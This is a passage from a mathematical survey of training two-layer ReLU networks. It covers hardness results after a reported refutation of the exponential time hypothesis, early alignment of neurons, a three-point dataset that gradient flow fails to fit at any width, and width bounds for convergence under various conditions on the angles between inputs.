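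OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Fortnow (2026) describes the new algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Its exponent is of order n log log n/√(log n), which eventually drops below cn for every positive c, though very slowly. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

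The refutation removes the support for two lower bounds on training time. One excluded any algorithm that runs in time 2^(o(n)) on n data points, where o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than n. The other excluded running times of F(d)·n^(o(d)), from which Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier had concluded that brute-force search over activation patterns is essentially optimal. Both bounds may still be true, since refuting their premise does not refute them. The refutation also does not automatically speed up training. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables, and the same could well be true of training.

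The results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. To make all of NP subexponential, an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))), and the new one is much slower. W[1]-hardness is subtler because ETH used to be a reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the refutation collapses only a class called M[1] into FPT. W[1] contains M[1], and nobody has shown that W[1] also collapses.

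| Result | Network | Fit required | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest: NP-complete | 2 hidden threshold neurons, any dimension | no classification errors | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Goel and colleagues: NP-hard | 2 ReLUs, any dimension | zero loss | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Froese and Hertrich: NP-hard | growing width, 2 inputs | zero loss | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Froese and Hertrich: no F(d)·n^c time | 4 ReLUs | zero loss | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
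| Bertschinger and colleagues: ∃ℝ-complete | growing width, 2 inputs, 2 outputs | zero error | none for completeness | stands |
| No 2^(o(n)) time | ReLU networks | lowest loss | ETH | loses its support |
| No F(d)·n^(o(d)) time | ReLU networks | lowest loss | ETH | loses its support |

Weaker hypotheses may restore much of what was lost. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which satisfiability problems of length L cannot be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The new algorithm does not contradict this hypothesis. The paper proves that if a polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas into instances of another problem, and those instances are roughly proportional in size to the formulas, then the same kind of bound holds for that problem. Under the hypothesis, such a reduction from 3-SAT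 to training would exclude running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0, rather than all running times of 2^(o(n)).

For the bound in terms of dimension, the natural substitute is the k×k Clique Hypothesis. Clique is the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other. In the k×k version, the vertices are arranged in a k×k grid and the clique must use one vertex from each row. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm solves this version in time 2^(o(k log k)). Molter reports that this again rules out a running time of F(k)·n^(o(k)) for the ordinary Clique problem. A lower bound for training would also be restored if its proof translates Clique into a dataset whose dimension is proportional to k.

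### Objections

NP-hardness concerns worst cases. A hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle in the positions of the data points, and real data isn't arranged that way. So hardness gives no reason to expect gradient descent to fail on photographs, and its success there does not contradict any of these theorems. But a proof that it succeeds on typical data has to define "typical", and that definition is an assumption about the data. Assuming only that the inputs are random is not enough, since bad local minima exist even for Gaussian inputs. Most real datasets also meet the conditions under which Yun and colleagues prove that such minima exist, so the minima are not limited to worst cases.

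A second objection is that practical networks are wide enough to fit almost any dataset. With biases, n neurons are indeed enough to fit n distinct inputs. Choose a direction u in which the inputs have different projections, and number them in increasing order of u·x_i. Let neuron i compute max(0, u·x − b_i), with b_i between u·x_(i−1) and u·x_i, so that it is positive on x_i and all later points but zero on the earlier ones. Then choose the output weights one at a time. The first makes the network fit x_1, the second corrects the output at x_2 without changing it at x_1, and so on. In *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, Boob, Dey and Lan (2018) study a network that is NP-hard to train in general, and likewise give a polynomial-time algorithm that fits the data when the first hidden layer is wide enough.

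The third premise therefore fails once the width reaches n. But these algorithms set the neurons' weights directly, while gradient descent can still get stuck at the bad stationary points. Yun and colleagues cite a result by Venturi and colleagues that at width n or more, the loss has no "spurious valleys", so from any point some path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever increasing. In the three-point example, such a path exists with only two neurons. The neuron with output weight 0 can be rotated without changing the loss until it is active only on x = 1, and raising its output weight then lowers the loss. Gradient flow does not follow this path because the gradient is zero where the path begins. Proofs for very wide networks avoid the problem by starting from large weights, but they still need a condition on the angles between the inputs. Boursier and Flammarion show that training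 from small weights can fail at any width.

The strongest objection is that a bad minimum matters only if training reaches it. Large networks often train without trouble. Wang and colleagues mention VGG19, an image classifier with 20 million weights that reaches top accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The three-point example also suggests that getting stuck can be rare. A neuron with input weights (u, b) is active on all three points only if b > |u|, which holds for a quarter of all directions. The chance that all m neurons start active on all three points is 4^(−m), or 1/16 for two neurons and about one in a million for ten. Even then, training may leave this region before it gets stuck.

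For every dataset that meets the conditions of Yun and colleagues, and at every finite width from 2 upwards, gradient flow from Gaussian starting weights still has a positive probability of failure. As long as all neurons stay active on all the data, the loss is a polynomial in the weights. Gradient flow that starts close enough to a local minimum of a polynomial ends with the same loss as that minimum. Gaussian starting weights land that close with positive probability, so a guarantee can hold with high probability at best.

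Failure is not always rare. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen data point per step, got stuck in bad local minima on separable data. They cite a proof that this happens with high probability under some conditions. To fix this, they add random noise so that a data point can move neurons that are dead on it. The modified algorithm provably reaches zero loss from any starting weights and at any width that can represent both classes, but only if the data are linearly separable.

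A proof that ordinary gradient descent avoids the bad points has to track the weights from the start of training. The direction in which a neuron turns depends on the inputs it is active on and the size of their errors, and both can change as it turns. Without some knowledge of how the inputs lie relative to each other, each neuron has about n^d possible activation patterns, and the proof would have to control the order in which every neuron passes through them.

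## Early alignment of neurons, and how it can stop a network of any width from fitting its data

When the starting weights are small, the first phase of training is simple enough to describe for almost any dataset. The neurons turn towards a few directions that depend only on the data, while their weights stay small. Theorists call this early alignment. Many proofs for specially structured data start from it, but it can also stop a network of any width from fitting its data.

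### Small weights decouple the neurons

The equations of motion for neuron j were dw_j/dt = a_j g_j and da_j/dt = w_j·g_j. Written out,

g_j = (1/n) Σ_i r_i φ′(w_j·x_i) x_i,

where r_i is minus the slope of the loss at the current output f(x_i). For the square loss, r_i is the error y_i − f(x_i). For the logistic loss, it is y_i/(1 + e^(y_i f(x_i))).

While the weights are small, the outputs f(x_i) are close to zero, so r_i is close to y_i for the square loss and to y_i/2 for the logistic loss. If we replace r_i with these constants, g_j becomes the gradient at w_j of a fixed function, the alignment function G:

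- G(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i y_i φ(w·x_i) for the logistic loss;
- G(w) = (1/n) Σ_i y_i φ(w·x_i) for the square loss.

The replacement amounts to linearising the loss around output zero, where L(θ) is approximately L(0) − Σ_j a_j G(w_j). Since w·∇G(w) = G(w), the equations of motion turn into

dw_j/dt = a_j ∇G(w_j) and da_j/dt = G(w_j).

No other neuron appears in them, which is why neurons with small weights move almost independently.

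### Directions settle before the weights grow

Suppose that |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ at the start, which balancedness then preserves. Let s_j be the sign of a_j and u_j = w_j/‖w_j‖ the neuron's direction. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) separate the motion into a part for the norm and a part for the direction:

d(ln‖w_j‖)/dt = s_j G(u_j) and du_j/dt = s_j (∇G(u_j) − G(u_j) u_j).

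The bracket is the part of the gradient tangent to the unit sphere. Neurons with positive output weights therefore climb G on the sphere, and those with negative output weights descend it.

The norm ‖w_j‖ does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation. A neuron therefore turns at the same speed however small its weights are, while its norm changes at a speed proportional to the norm itself, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) also points out. Starting from a smaller scale λ gives the neuron more time to turn, of order ln(1/λ), before its output is large enough to matter.

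G is linear on each cone of weight vectors that share an activation pattern, so its gradient there is a constant vector D. Inside the cone, w_j moves parallel to D, so the part of w_j perpendicular to D doesn't change. If a neuron with a positive output weight starts at right angles to D with norm 0.001, the sine of its angle to D has dropped to 0.01 by the time its norm is 0.1. At that point the neuron is within 0.6° of D but adds at most 0.01‖x‖ to the output.

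A neuron stops turning where the gradient of G points along u_j or directly against it. Such a direction is a critical direction of G, and it is called extremal if the gradient is not zero. At a kink of G, some member of the Clarke subdifferential must satisfy the condition. Each cone contains at most one extremal direction. Many contain none, because D and −D both lie in other cones.

In the earlier example, with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) both labelled +1, G for the logistic loss has three local maxima on the unit circle. One is (0, 1), where G is 0.125, and the others are the directions of the two inputs, where G is about 0.258. Neurons with positive output weights that start active on both inputs turn towards (0, 1), and those that start active on only one input turn towards that input. The cone leading to (0, 1) covers 8% of all directions. G is the growth rate of a neuron's norm, so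 the neurons in this cone also grow more slowly. When the neurons pointing at the inputs have grown 1,000-fold, those at (0, 1) have grown about 28-fold. A neuron's contribution to the output scales with the square of its weights, so a neuron at (0, 1) then contributes less than a thousandth as much as one that started at the same size and turned towards an input.

### From a heuristic to two theorems

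Maennel and colleagues began with a puzzling result. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to fit the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 at five equally spaced points. The network learned an irregular curve through the points when the starting weights were larger, but usually joined the points with straight lines when the weights were small. The kinks of the individual neurons first moved and lined up with each other while the loss hardly changed, and the loss fell only after that.

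They concluded that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, training can produce only finitely many functions, which depend on the data and not on the width. Part of their argument is informal (they call it a "physicist's proof"), and it doesn't show how small the starting weights must be for the conclusion to hold.

Maennel and colleagues also noticed that if all the targets are positive and the inputs lie in the unit ball, with a 1 appended to each, the only extremal direction is one where a neuron is active on every data point. All the useful neurons then merge into one, which generally can't fit the data. They expected realistic training to escape this problem, because small but finite starting weights could leave a few neurons in every cone that could grow later.

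Two theorems from 2024 give rigorous statements of early alignment. Boursier and Flammarion draw the starting weights at random and multiply them by λ/√m, so that their total size is of order λ at any width. They assume that G has no saddle point, which is a critical direction that is neither a local maximum nor a local minimum. If λ is small enough, then after a time of order ln(1/λ) nearly every neuron either points in an extremal direction or is inactive on all the data. The extremal direction is a local maximum of G if the neuron's output weight is positive and a local minimum if it is negative. For λ = 10⁻⁸, one choice of the constants in the theorem gives a network output of order 10⁻⁸ at that time, with an alignment error of order 0.01 in the steepest extremal direction and larger errors in the others.

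The threshold for λ depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also holds in the limit of infinitely many neurons. For general data, it is unclear how the threshold depends on the number of points and the input dimension. The theorem leaves out neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the gradient of G, because they can take arbitrarily long to turn round. It also excludes saddle points of G, because they cause the same delay. G has no saddle points when the inputs are two-dimensional.

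Tsoy and Konstantinov show in their Theorem 4.1 that, of the aligned neurons, those near the global extrema of |G| grow fastest. They call these neurons prominent. When the prominent neurons reach a small size r, all the others have size at most of order r^(1+κ) for some positive κ, so the others' share of the output vanishes as r goes to zero. On the order of ln(1/δ) neurons are enough to find any particular global extremum with probability 1 − δ.

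Theorem 4.4 describes the prominent neurons until their weights reach a size that does not depend on the initialization scale. Up to that point, the network behaves like a small one with a single neuron for each global extremum. The theorem assumes a regularity condition that keeps the data points away from the activation boundaries of the prominent neurons.

| | Boursier and Flammarion | Tsoy and Konstantinov |
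|---|---|---|
| Loss | square, logistic and similar losses | logistic |
| Activation | ReLU and leaky ReLU | ReLU averaged over a tiny ball around each input |
| Starting weights | \|a_j\| at least ‖w_j‖ | \|a_j\| equal to ‖w_j‖ |
| Main restriction | G has no saddle point | odd input dimension |
| Starting scale | explicit threshold, the same for every width | tends to zero at a fixed width |
| Neurons found | at any local extremum of G | prominent ones at global extrema of \|G\|, the rest negligible |
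| Phase covered | while all weights are small | until the weights reach a fixed size |

The restriction to odd dimensions is an artefact of the proof, and Tsoy and Konstantinov expect the result to hold in even dimensions too. Their theorems would discard the neurons at (0, 1) in the example above, whereas Boursier and Flammarion's would keep them. The two results are compatible because a neuron can be well aligned and still be too small to matter.

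Both theorems are about gradient flow, but alignment also occurs with finite steps. For Gaussian inputs and a linear target, *When Both Layers Learn* proves that two neurons come close to their final directions after a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that alignment came before fitting in all 60 runs of stochastic gradient descent on 20-dimensional Gaussian data, at widths of 4, 16 and 64.

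Once the first neurons have grown, the remaining small ones follow a new alignment function, with the current values of r_i in place of the initial ones. Kunin and colleagues model training as a repeating cycle in which small neurons align, one of them grows, the loss drops, and the others start to align with what is left to fit. They prove that this model is exact in the small-weight limit for a simple type of linear network, but it remains unproved for general two-layer networks. The cycle can continue only while some small neurons can still turn in a useful direction, and early alignment can leave none that can.

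### Three points that defeat every width

Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens in a regression problem with three data points. Their theorem covers a whole range of positions and targets, including the following:

| Input | Input with a 1 appended | Target |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | x_1 = (−0.9, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | x_2 = (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | x_3 = (0.9, 1) | 1 |

Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly. If their output weights are 1 and their input weights are (19/18, 1/20) and (−19/18, 1/20), one neuron outputs 1 at the right-hand point, the other outputs 1 at the left-hand point, and each outputs 0.05 at the middle point.

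Gradient flow from small weights does not find this solution. All the targets are positive, and so are all the dot products between inputs (the smallest is x_1·x_3 = 0.19). In the alignment phase, a neuron with a positive output weight moves along a positive combination of the inputs on which it is active. Its dot product with every input therefore increases. If it starts out active on at least one point, it stays active there and eventually becomes active on all three. It then turns towards the only extremal direction of G, which is that of

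(1/3)(y_1 x_1 + y_2 x_2 + y_3 x_3) = (0, 0.7).

Neurons with positive output weights never move if they start inactive on all three points, as about 27% of them do when their directions are uniformly random. Neurons with negative output weights shrink, because a negative contribution takes the output further from the positive targets.

The merged neurons now grow together. They are active on every point, so the network is linear on the data, and in this symmetric example it outputs the same number c at all three points. For balanced weights, c obeys dc/dt = 2c(0.7 − c) and rises from almost zero to 0.7, which is the mean of the targets and the least-squares fit. The loss has then dropped from 0.335 to 0.09, leaving errors of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3.

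To reduce the loss further, the network would have to bend. The new alignment function, with the errors in place of the targets, is

(1/3)(0.3 φ(w·x_1) − 0.6 φ(w·x_2) + 0.3 φ(w·x_3)).

It is positive for a neuron that is active only on x_3, so a small neuron of this kind with a positive output weight would grow and improve the fit. But none are left, because every neuron with a positive output weight is active either on all three points, in which case the new function is zero, or on none.

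A neuron with a negative output weight could grow only where the new function is negative, but the function is never negative. The errors of a least-squares fit satisfy 0.3x_1 − 0.6x_2 + 0.3x_3 = 0, so for a neuron that is active on x_2 and x_3 but not on x_1, the function equals −0.1 w·x_1. This is at least zero because the neuron is inactive on x_1. The same argument applies to a neuron that is active on x_1 and x_2 but not on x_3, and no neuron can be active on x_2 alone.

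Training therefore ends with an output of 0.7 at every point. The theorem proves this for every width, as long as λ is below a threshold that depends only on the data and at least one neuron with a positive output weight starts out active on some point. Without such a neuron, the network ends up with an even higher loss. Finite starting weights therefore don't leave useful neurons behind in this case, contrary to what Maennel and colleagues hoped.

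Early alignment makes this kind of bad minimum typical, because the neurons rotate into that region from almost anywhere. It looked rare earlier, when its probability for three similar points was 4^(−m).

For general data in the theorem's range, the merged neurons also change direction as they grow, and most of the proof is about controlling their direction and growth together. The theorem allows each coordinate and target to vary within a margin of up to 1/6, so the failure doesn't require exact data values.

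In an experiment outside that range, Boursier and Flammarion trained 200,000 neurons on the inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125 with targets 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After two million steps, the network had converged to the least-squares line, which predicts about 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64. They also trained a network on 40 points generated by a network of eight neurons. The trained network was equivalent to one with five neurons and did not fit two small bumps in the data.

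Several changes to the setup let the network fit the three-point example. If some neurons start with |a_j| < ‖w_j‖, their output weights can change sign during alignment, which leaves neurons in enough directions to fit the data. A leaky ReLU also works if the network is wide enough for its starting scale, because no neuron is ever completely inactive and some turn very slowly. However, training still failed in the 40-point experiment, where the starting weights did not meet the balancedness condition, and Boursier and Flammarion expect that it would also fail with a leaky ReLU on slightly more complicated data. Whether the same failure can occur in classification is an open question.

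### Guarantees for infinitely wide networks

These failures seem to contradict a guarantee by Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*. They study infinitely wide networks in what is called the mean-field regime, where a network is described by the distribution of its neurons over all possible weights. The output is linear in this distribution, so the loss is a convex function of it. But gradient flow moves the individual neurons, and it can have stationary points that are not global minima. Chizat and Bach prove that if the neurons initially point in all directions, with both signs of output weight, and if the flow converges, then its limit is a global minimum.

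The proof uses the fact that whenever the loss is above its minimum, adding a neuron that points in some direction would reduce it. Neurons that already point in roughly that direction then grow exponentially, so the flow cannot settle at a loss above the minimum. The proof works only if the neurons still cover all directions late in training.

Neurons that initially cover every direction continue to do so during training if the network's output is a differentiable function of its weights, but they may not in a ReLU network trained on finitely many data points. In the three-point example, consider a neuron with a positive output weight that is barely active on x_3 and inactive on the other two points. It turns at full speed, while a neighbour just across the activation boundary is inactive on all three points and does not move. A gap opens between them, and no neuron ever fills it. With a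 differentiable activation, the speed would fall smoothly to zero at the boundary, so slower neurons would always remain in between.

Chizat and Bach avoid the problem by stating their ReLU result for a different parameterisation that makes the output differentiable. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence to the lowest possible loss when the neurons start in all directions. Boursier and Flammarion explain that this analysis needs infinitely many data points, which smooth out the kinks. These assumptions are essential, though they had looked merely technical.

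*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the guarantee to the smooth activations GELU and SiLU, which resemble the ReLU, and to a single layer of attention, the main component of modern language models. The paper still assumes, without proof, that the distribution of neurons converges, and proves that the limit is then a global minimum. These mean-field results also do not give a finite width or a training time that would be enough.

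Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks to imitate one with 4 neurons. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100, so moderate width can be enough when the data are favourable.

### More data can prevent a perfect fit

Failures like the one in the three-point example can also appear when the dataset becomes large. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) studies targets of the form y_i = x_i·β + noise, where β is a fixed vector and the noise averages to zero.

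With many data points, the average that defines G is close to its expected value. The noise drops out of this expectation. If x and −x are equally likely, then the half of the inputs on which a neuron is active contributes half of the full average, so for the square loss

G(w) ≈ ½ w·Σβ,

where Σ now stands for the matrix of expected products of the input coordinates, not a sum. This function is linear on the whole sphere, so it has a single maximum, in the direction of Σβ, and a single minimum in the opposite direction. The gradients of the actual G differ from the expected ones by an amount of order √(d ln n / n). Once this is small enough, the neurons with positive output weights gather around one direction and those with negative output weights around the other. With few data points there can be far more extremal directions, up to order 2^n for n orthogonal inputs.

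According to the theorem, if n is at least of order d³ log d and the starting scale is at most of order 1/d, the network converges to the function that two neurons would compute. One neuron gives the least-squares fit on the inputs with x·β > 0, and the other gives the least-squares fit on the rest. Together they come close to the ordinary least-squares fit on all the data. The result holds at every width, even though a sufficiently wide network could fit every point, including the noise. The failure probability is of order d²/n + 2^(−m). Boursier and Flammarion use the term "optimisation threshold" for the number of data points beyond which training no longer fits them all.

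The assumptions are strong. The inputs must be spread almost uniformly in all directions, no input may be almost perpendicular to β, and every output weight must start at least twice as large as the norm of the input weights.

The experiments relax some of these assumptions. With standard Gaussian inputs in d = 5 dimensions and 10,000 neurons, stochastic gradient descent fitted training sets exactly only up to around n = 3,000. At n = 500, 69% of the neurons pointed more than about 26° away from both the least-squares direction and its opposite. At n = 5,000, at least 91% were within that angle of one or the other. The remaining neurons fitted a few extra points but made little difference to the loss.

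Large steps are another possible explanation, since Qiao and colleagues have argued that they make a perfect fit unstable for one-dimensional inputs. But Boursier and Flammarion still saw no perfect fit with very small steps, so early alignment appears to be a separate cause. They found similar behaviour with the GELU activation. This does not contradict the result of Petit and colleagues, which concerns infinitely many neurons and assumes that training converges.

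Failing to fit the training data can be an advantage when the targets are noisy. A network that fits every noisy target also reproduces the noise, and in a fixed dimension its error on new data typically stays above the lowest possible value however much data it receives. The excess error of least squares, by contrast, shrinks like d/n. Accordingly, the loss on new data in the experiment was much lower above the threshold than below it, and close to the noise level. The benefit also requires a target function simple enough for the few remaining directions to represent. If the three targets in the earlier example are exact, failing to fit them has no such benefit.

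## Angles between the inputs: from non-parallel to orthogonal

A bias-free ReLU network needs some condition on its inputs because f(2x) = 2f(x). If the inputs 1 and 2 both have target 1 and the network outputs c at x = 1, the squared errors sum to (c − 1)² + (2c − 1)², which is at least 0.2 for every c. The same problem arises whenever two inputs point in the same direction and their targets are not proportional to their lengths.

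The mildest condition on the angles only rules out parallel inputs. Adding a bias is equivalent to appending a 1 to each input, so any two distinct inputs then satisfy the condition. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which are not parallel. Stronger conditions require the inputs to be nearly or exactly perpendicular, but the proofs then work for much narrower networks. For 1,000 data points, the required width falls from something like 10²⁵ neurons to 47.

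### Non-parallel inputs and very wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that if no two inputs are parallel, gradient descent drives the square loss of a sufficiently wide ReLU network to zero. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) (a_1 φ(w_1·x) + … + a_m φ(w_m·x)).

Each output weight is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, while the input weights start as standard Gaussians. The inputs have length 1, and the loss is a sum over the data points instead of an average.

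The proof follows the predictions, not the weights. Let r_i = y_i − f(x_i) be the error at x_i. Gradient flow moves w_j along the sum of r_k x_k over the points on which neuron j is active, and the chain rule turns this into

df(x_i)/dt = Σ_k H_ik r_k, where H_ik = (x_i·x_k) × (share of neurons active on both x_i and x_k).

Each entry of the matrix H is the dot product of the gradients of two predictions, so H is a Gram matrix and has no negative eigenvalues. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive number κ, the total squared error ‖r‖² shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2κt). This eigenvalue bound implies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality along the training path, with a constant that comes from the data.

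In an infinitely wide network, the share of neurons active on both of two inputs at an angle α (in radians) starts out equal to the probability that a random weight vector is active on both, which is (π − α)/2π. H therefore starts out as a fixed matrix H∞ with entries cos α · (π − α)/2π. Jacot and colleagues had studied this matrix earlier in 2018, for networks of any depth, under the name neural tangent kernel (NTK). Du and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of H∞ is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

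It remains to show that H stays close to H∞ during training. H depends on the weights only through the activation patterns, and neuron j cannot switch on or off at x_i until w_j has moved by at least |w_j(0)·x_i|. Because of the factor 1/√m in the network, each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖r‖. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ0/2, ‖r‖ shrinks exponentially, so each weight vector travels a total distance of at most order √n ‖r(0)‖/(λ0√m). Each neuron in a wide network therefore moves very little, but the combined movement of all the neurons is enough to correct the predictions.

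In this argument, the errors shrink quickly only if the neurons barely move, which in turn requires the errors to shrink quickly. Du and colleagues resolve this circularity with a proof by contradiction. They consider the first moment when either property would fail, and show that the other would still hold then and rule out the failure.

The required width follows from comparing two distances. With probability 1 − ε, ‖r(0)‖ is at most of order √(n/ε), so each weight vector moves by at most about n/(λ0√(εm)). The smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2 if no weight vector moves further than about ελ0/n². The first distance is below the second if m is at least of order

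n⁶ / (λ0⁴ε³).

The theorem also covers finite steps, where a step size η of order λ0/n² multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2 at every step. With a slightly larger width, the guarantee extends to gradient flow that trains both layers. In an experiment with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and their weight vectors stayed closer to where they started.

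The three points that networks of every width failed to fit in the previous section are not parallel, so this theorem applies to them. When scaled to length 1, they have λ0 ≈ 0.11. A sufficiently wide network therefore fits them with high probability if it starts from large weights, although it fails if it starts from small ones. With large initial weights, the errors vanish before the neurons can merge.

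The drawback is that the hidden layer hardly learns anything. When the weights stay this close to their starting values, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

### What a small angle costs

For two inputs of length 1 at an angle α, the smallest eigenvalue is λ0 = ½ − |cos α|(π − α)/2π. The last column of this table is based on a width proportional to λ0⁻⁴, as in the theorem.

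| Angle between the inputs | λ0 | Required width, relative to 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 5 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 42,000 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 940 million |

For small angles, λ0 is close to α/(2π), so halving the angle multiplies the required width by about 16. When the inputs are exactly opposite, no neuron is active on both, so λ0 is again ½.

Even in the best case, when the inputs are orthogonal, the bound on the width is enormous. With 1,000 such inputs and a failure probability of 0.01, n⁶/(λ0⁴ε³) is 1.6 × 10²⁵, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Nobody thinks training needs a network anywhere near this wide. Du and colleagues deliberately used the simplest probability bounds and expected sharper ones to reduce the width.

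A small λ0 also slows training. If two inputs are 10° apart, the sum of their errors shrinks at rate 0.965 but the difference only at rate 0.035, so the network takes about 28 times as long to fit the difference between their targets as to fit the sum. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026) proves that a regularised form of Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, avoids this slowdown in infinitely wide networks with smooth activations. The paper still assumes that no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin, and describes this as a common requirement.

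### Narrower networks, and data with a density

Better probability estimates reduced the required width. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) considers inputs with random directions, where n is at least d and at most of order d². With fixed output weights, gradient descent reaches zero loss if the width is at least of order n²/d for a smoothed ReLU, or n⁴/d³ for the ReLU itself. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 10,000 or a million neurons, up to constants. In the paper's experiments, training succeeded once the number of weights exceeded the number of data points by a constant factor, which would be tens of neurons in this example.

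Training still barely changes the weights of these networks. With a smoothed ReLU and 10,000 neurons, the vector of all hidden weights starts with a length of about 1,000, and training moves it a distance of order √n, or about 32.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) does not rely on the lazy regime, and it requires the inputs to have a joint probability density instead of imposing a condition on their angles. In two or more dimensions, two inputs are then parallel with probability zero, but the angle between them can be arbitrarily small. The result covers many architectures, including a common type of transformer. It requires analytic activations such as tanh or GELU, which excludes the ReLU, and in Wang's main examples one layer must be wider than the number of data points times the output dimension.

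Wang uses the same kind of Gram matrix, but evaluates it at the current weights instead of the initial ones. If μ_s is its smallest eigenvalue at step s, then

‖∇L‖² ≥ (2μ_s/n) L.

For almost all starting weights, μ_s is positive at every step, but it can still tend to zero. If it does, the loss may not converge to zero. The theorem therefore guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is small. Wang also shows that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. This does not guarantee that the loss converges to zero, because training can approach a point in that set without ever entering the set.

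### Weakly correlated inputs

Dana and colleagues make a much stronger assumption about the angles and need far fewer neurons. Let C be the n × n matrix whose entries are the dot products x_i·x_k for i ≠ k, with zeros on the diagonal. Its operator norm ‖C‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The assumption is

‖C‖ < (1/√n) · (smallest ‖x_i‖²) · (smallest |y_i| / largest |y_i|).

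For two inputs of length 1 with targets 1 and −1, the condition is |x_1·x_2| < 0.707, so any angle between 45° and 135° is allowed. If the targets are 1 and 0.1, the inputs must be within about 4° of perpendicular. The condition tightens quickly as n grows. For 1,000 inputs of length 1 with targets ±1 and the same positive dot product between every pair, that dot product must be below 0.00003.

The theorem also requires |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ at the start. If the width is at least 4 ln(n/ε), the square loss converges to zero under gradient flow with probability at least 1 − ε, and it eventually shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least order 1/n. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, 47 neurons are enough.

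The proof has three steps:

1. The loss falls as long as every data point has an active neuron. For inputs of length 1, the relative rate of decrease μ(t) is at least (2/n)(1 − ‖C‖) times the smallest value, over all data points, of the average of a_j² counting only the neurons active on that point. (The network here is an average over neurons, not a sum.)
2. If a data point starts with an active neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the target, it always has one.
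3. With probability at least 1 − n(¾)^m, every data point starts with such a neuron.

The third step is the counting argument from the section on bad stationary points. The other two use the weak correlation.

In the first step, near-orthogonality prevents the errors from cancelling. The gradient for neuron j contains the sum of r_i x_i over its active points, and for nearly orthogonal inputs this sum is zero only if all those errors are zero. Gradient descent got stuck in the three-point example because 0.3x_1 − 0.6x_2 + 0.3x_3 = 0.

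For the second step, let x_i be a data point with a positive target y_i. Among the neurons with positive output weights, let neuron j be the one with the largest w_j·x_i. If the network's output at x_i is positive, at least one neuron with a positive output weight must be active there. If the output is zero or negative, the error r_i is at least y_i, and it increases w_j·x_i. The other data points can decrease w_j·x_i only through their dot products with x_i, and the bound on ‖C‖ keeps their combined effect smaller than that of r_i. So w_j·x_i rises before it can reach zero.

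This comparison assumes that the initial errors are no larger overall than the targets. This assumption is mild in high dimensions, because random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to every input and the initial output is small. The theorem doesn't otherwise limit the initialisation scale, so early alignment does no harm here.

The condition |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ on the starting norms matters even for orthogonal data. Dana and colleagues give an example in which training fails without it. The network has two neurons, and the data are two orthogonal inputs, one with a large positive target and one with a smaller negative target. Both neurons start active on both inputs, with output weights close to zero. The larger target dominates and makes both output weights positive. Each neuron then reduces its unwanted positive output on the second input until it is inactive there, so the negative target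 is never fitted. Under the condition, an output weight that starts negative stays negative, so its neuron can still be used to fit the second input.

Random inputs are weakly correlated only if the dimension is very high. For n random unit vectors in d dimensions, with d much larger than n, ‖C‖ is about 2√(n/d). With targets ±1, the assumption therefore requires d > 4n², or about four million dimensions for 1,000 data points. The version of the theorem for random data also requires 8 ln(n/ε) neurons, which is 93 in this example.

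### Orthogonal inputs

Inputs are orthogonal if x_i·x_k = 0 for every pair. There can be at most d of them in d dimensions, and the condition says nothing about the targets. With the square loss, each dot product between a neuron and an input then follows a simple equation:

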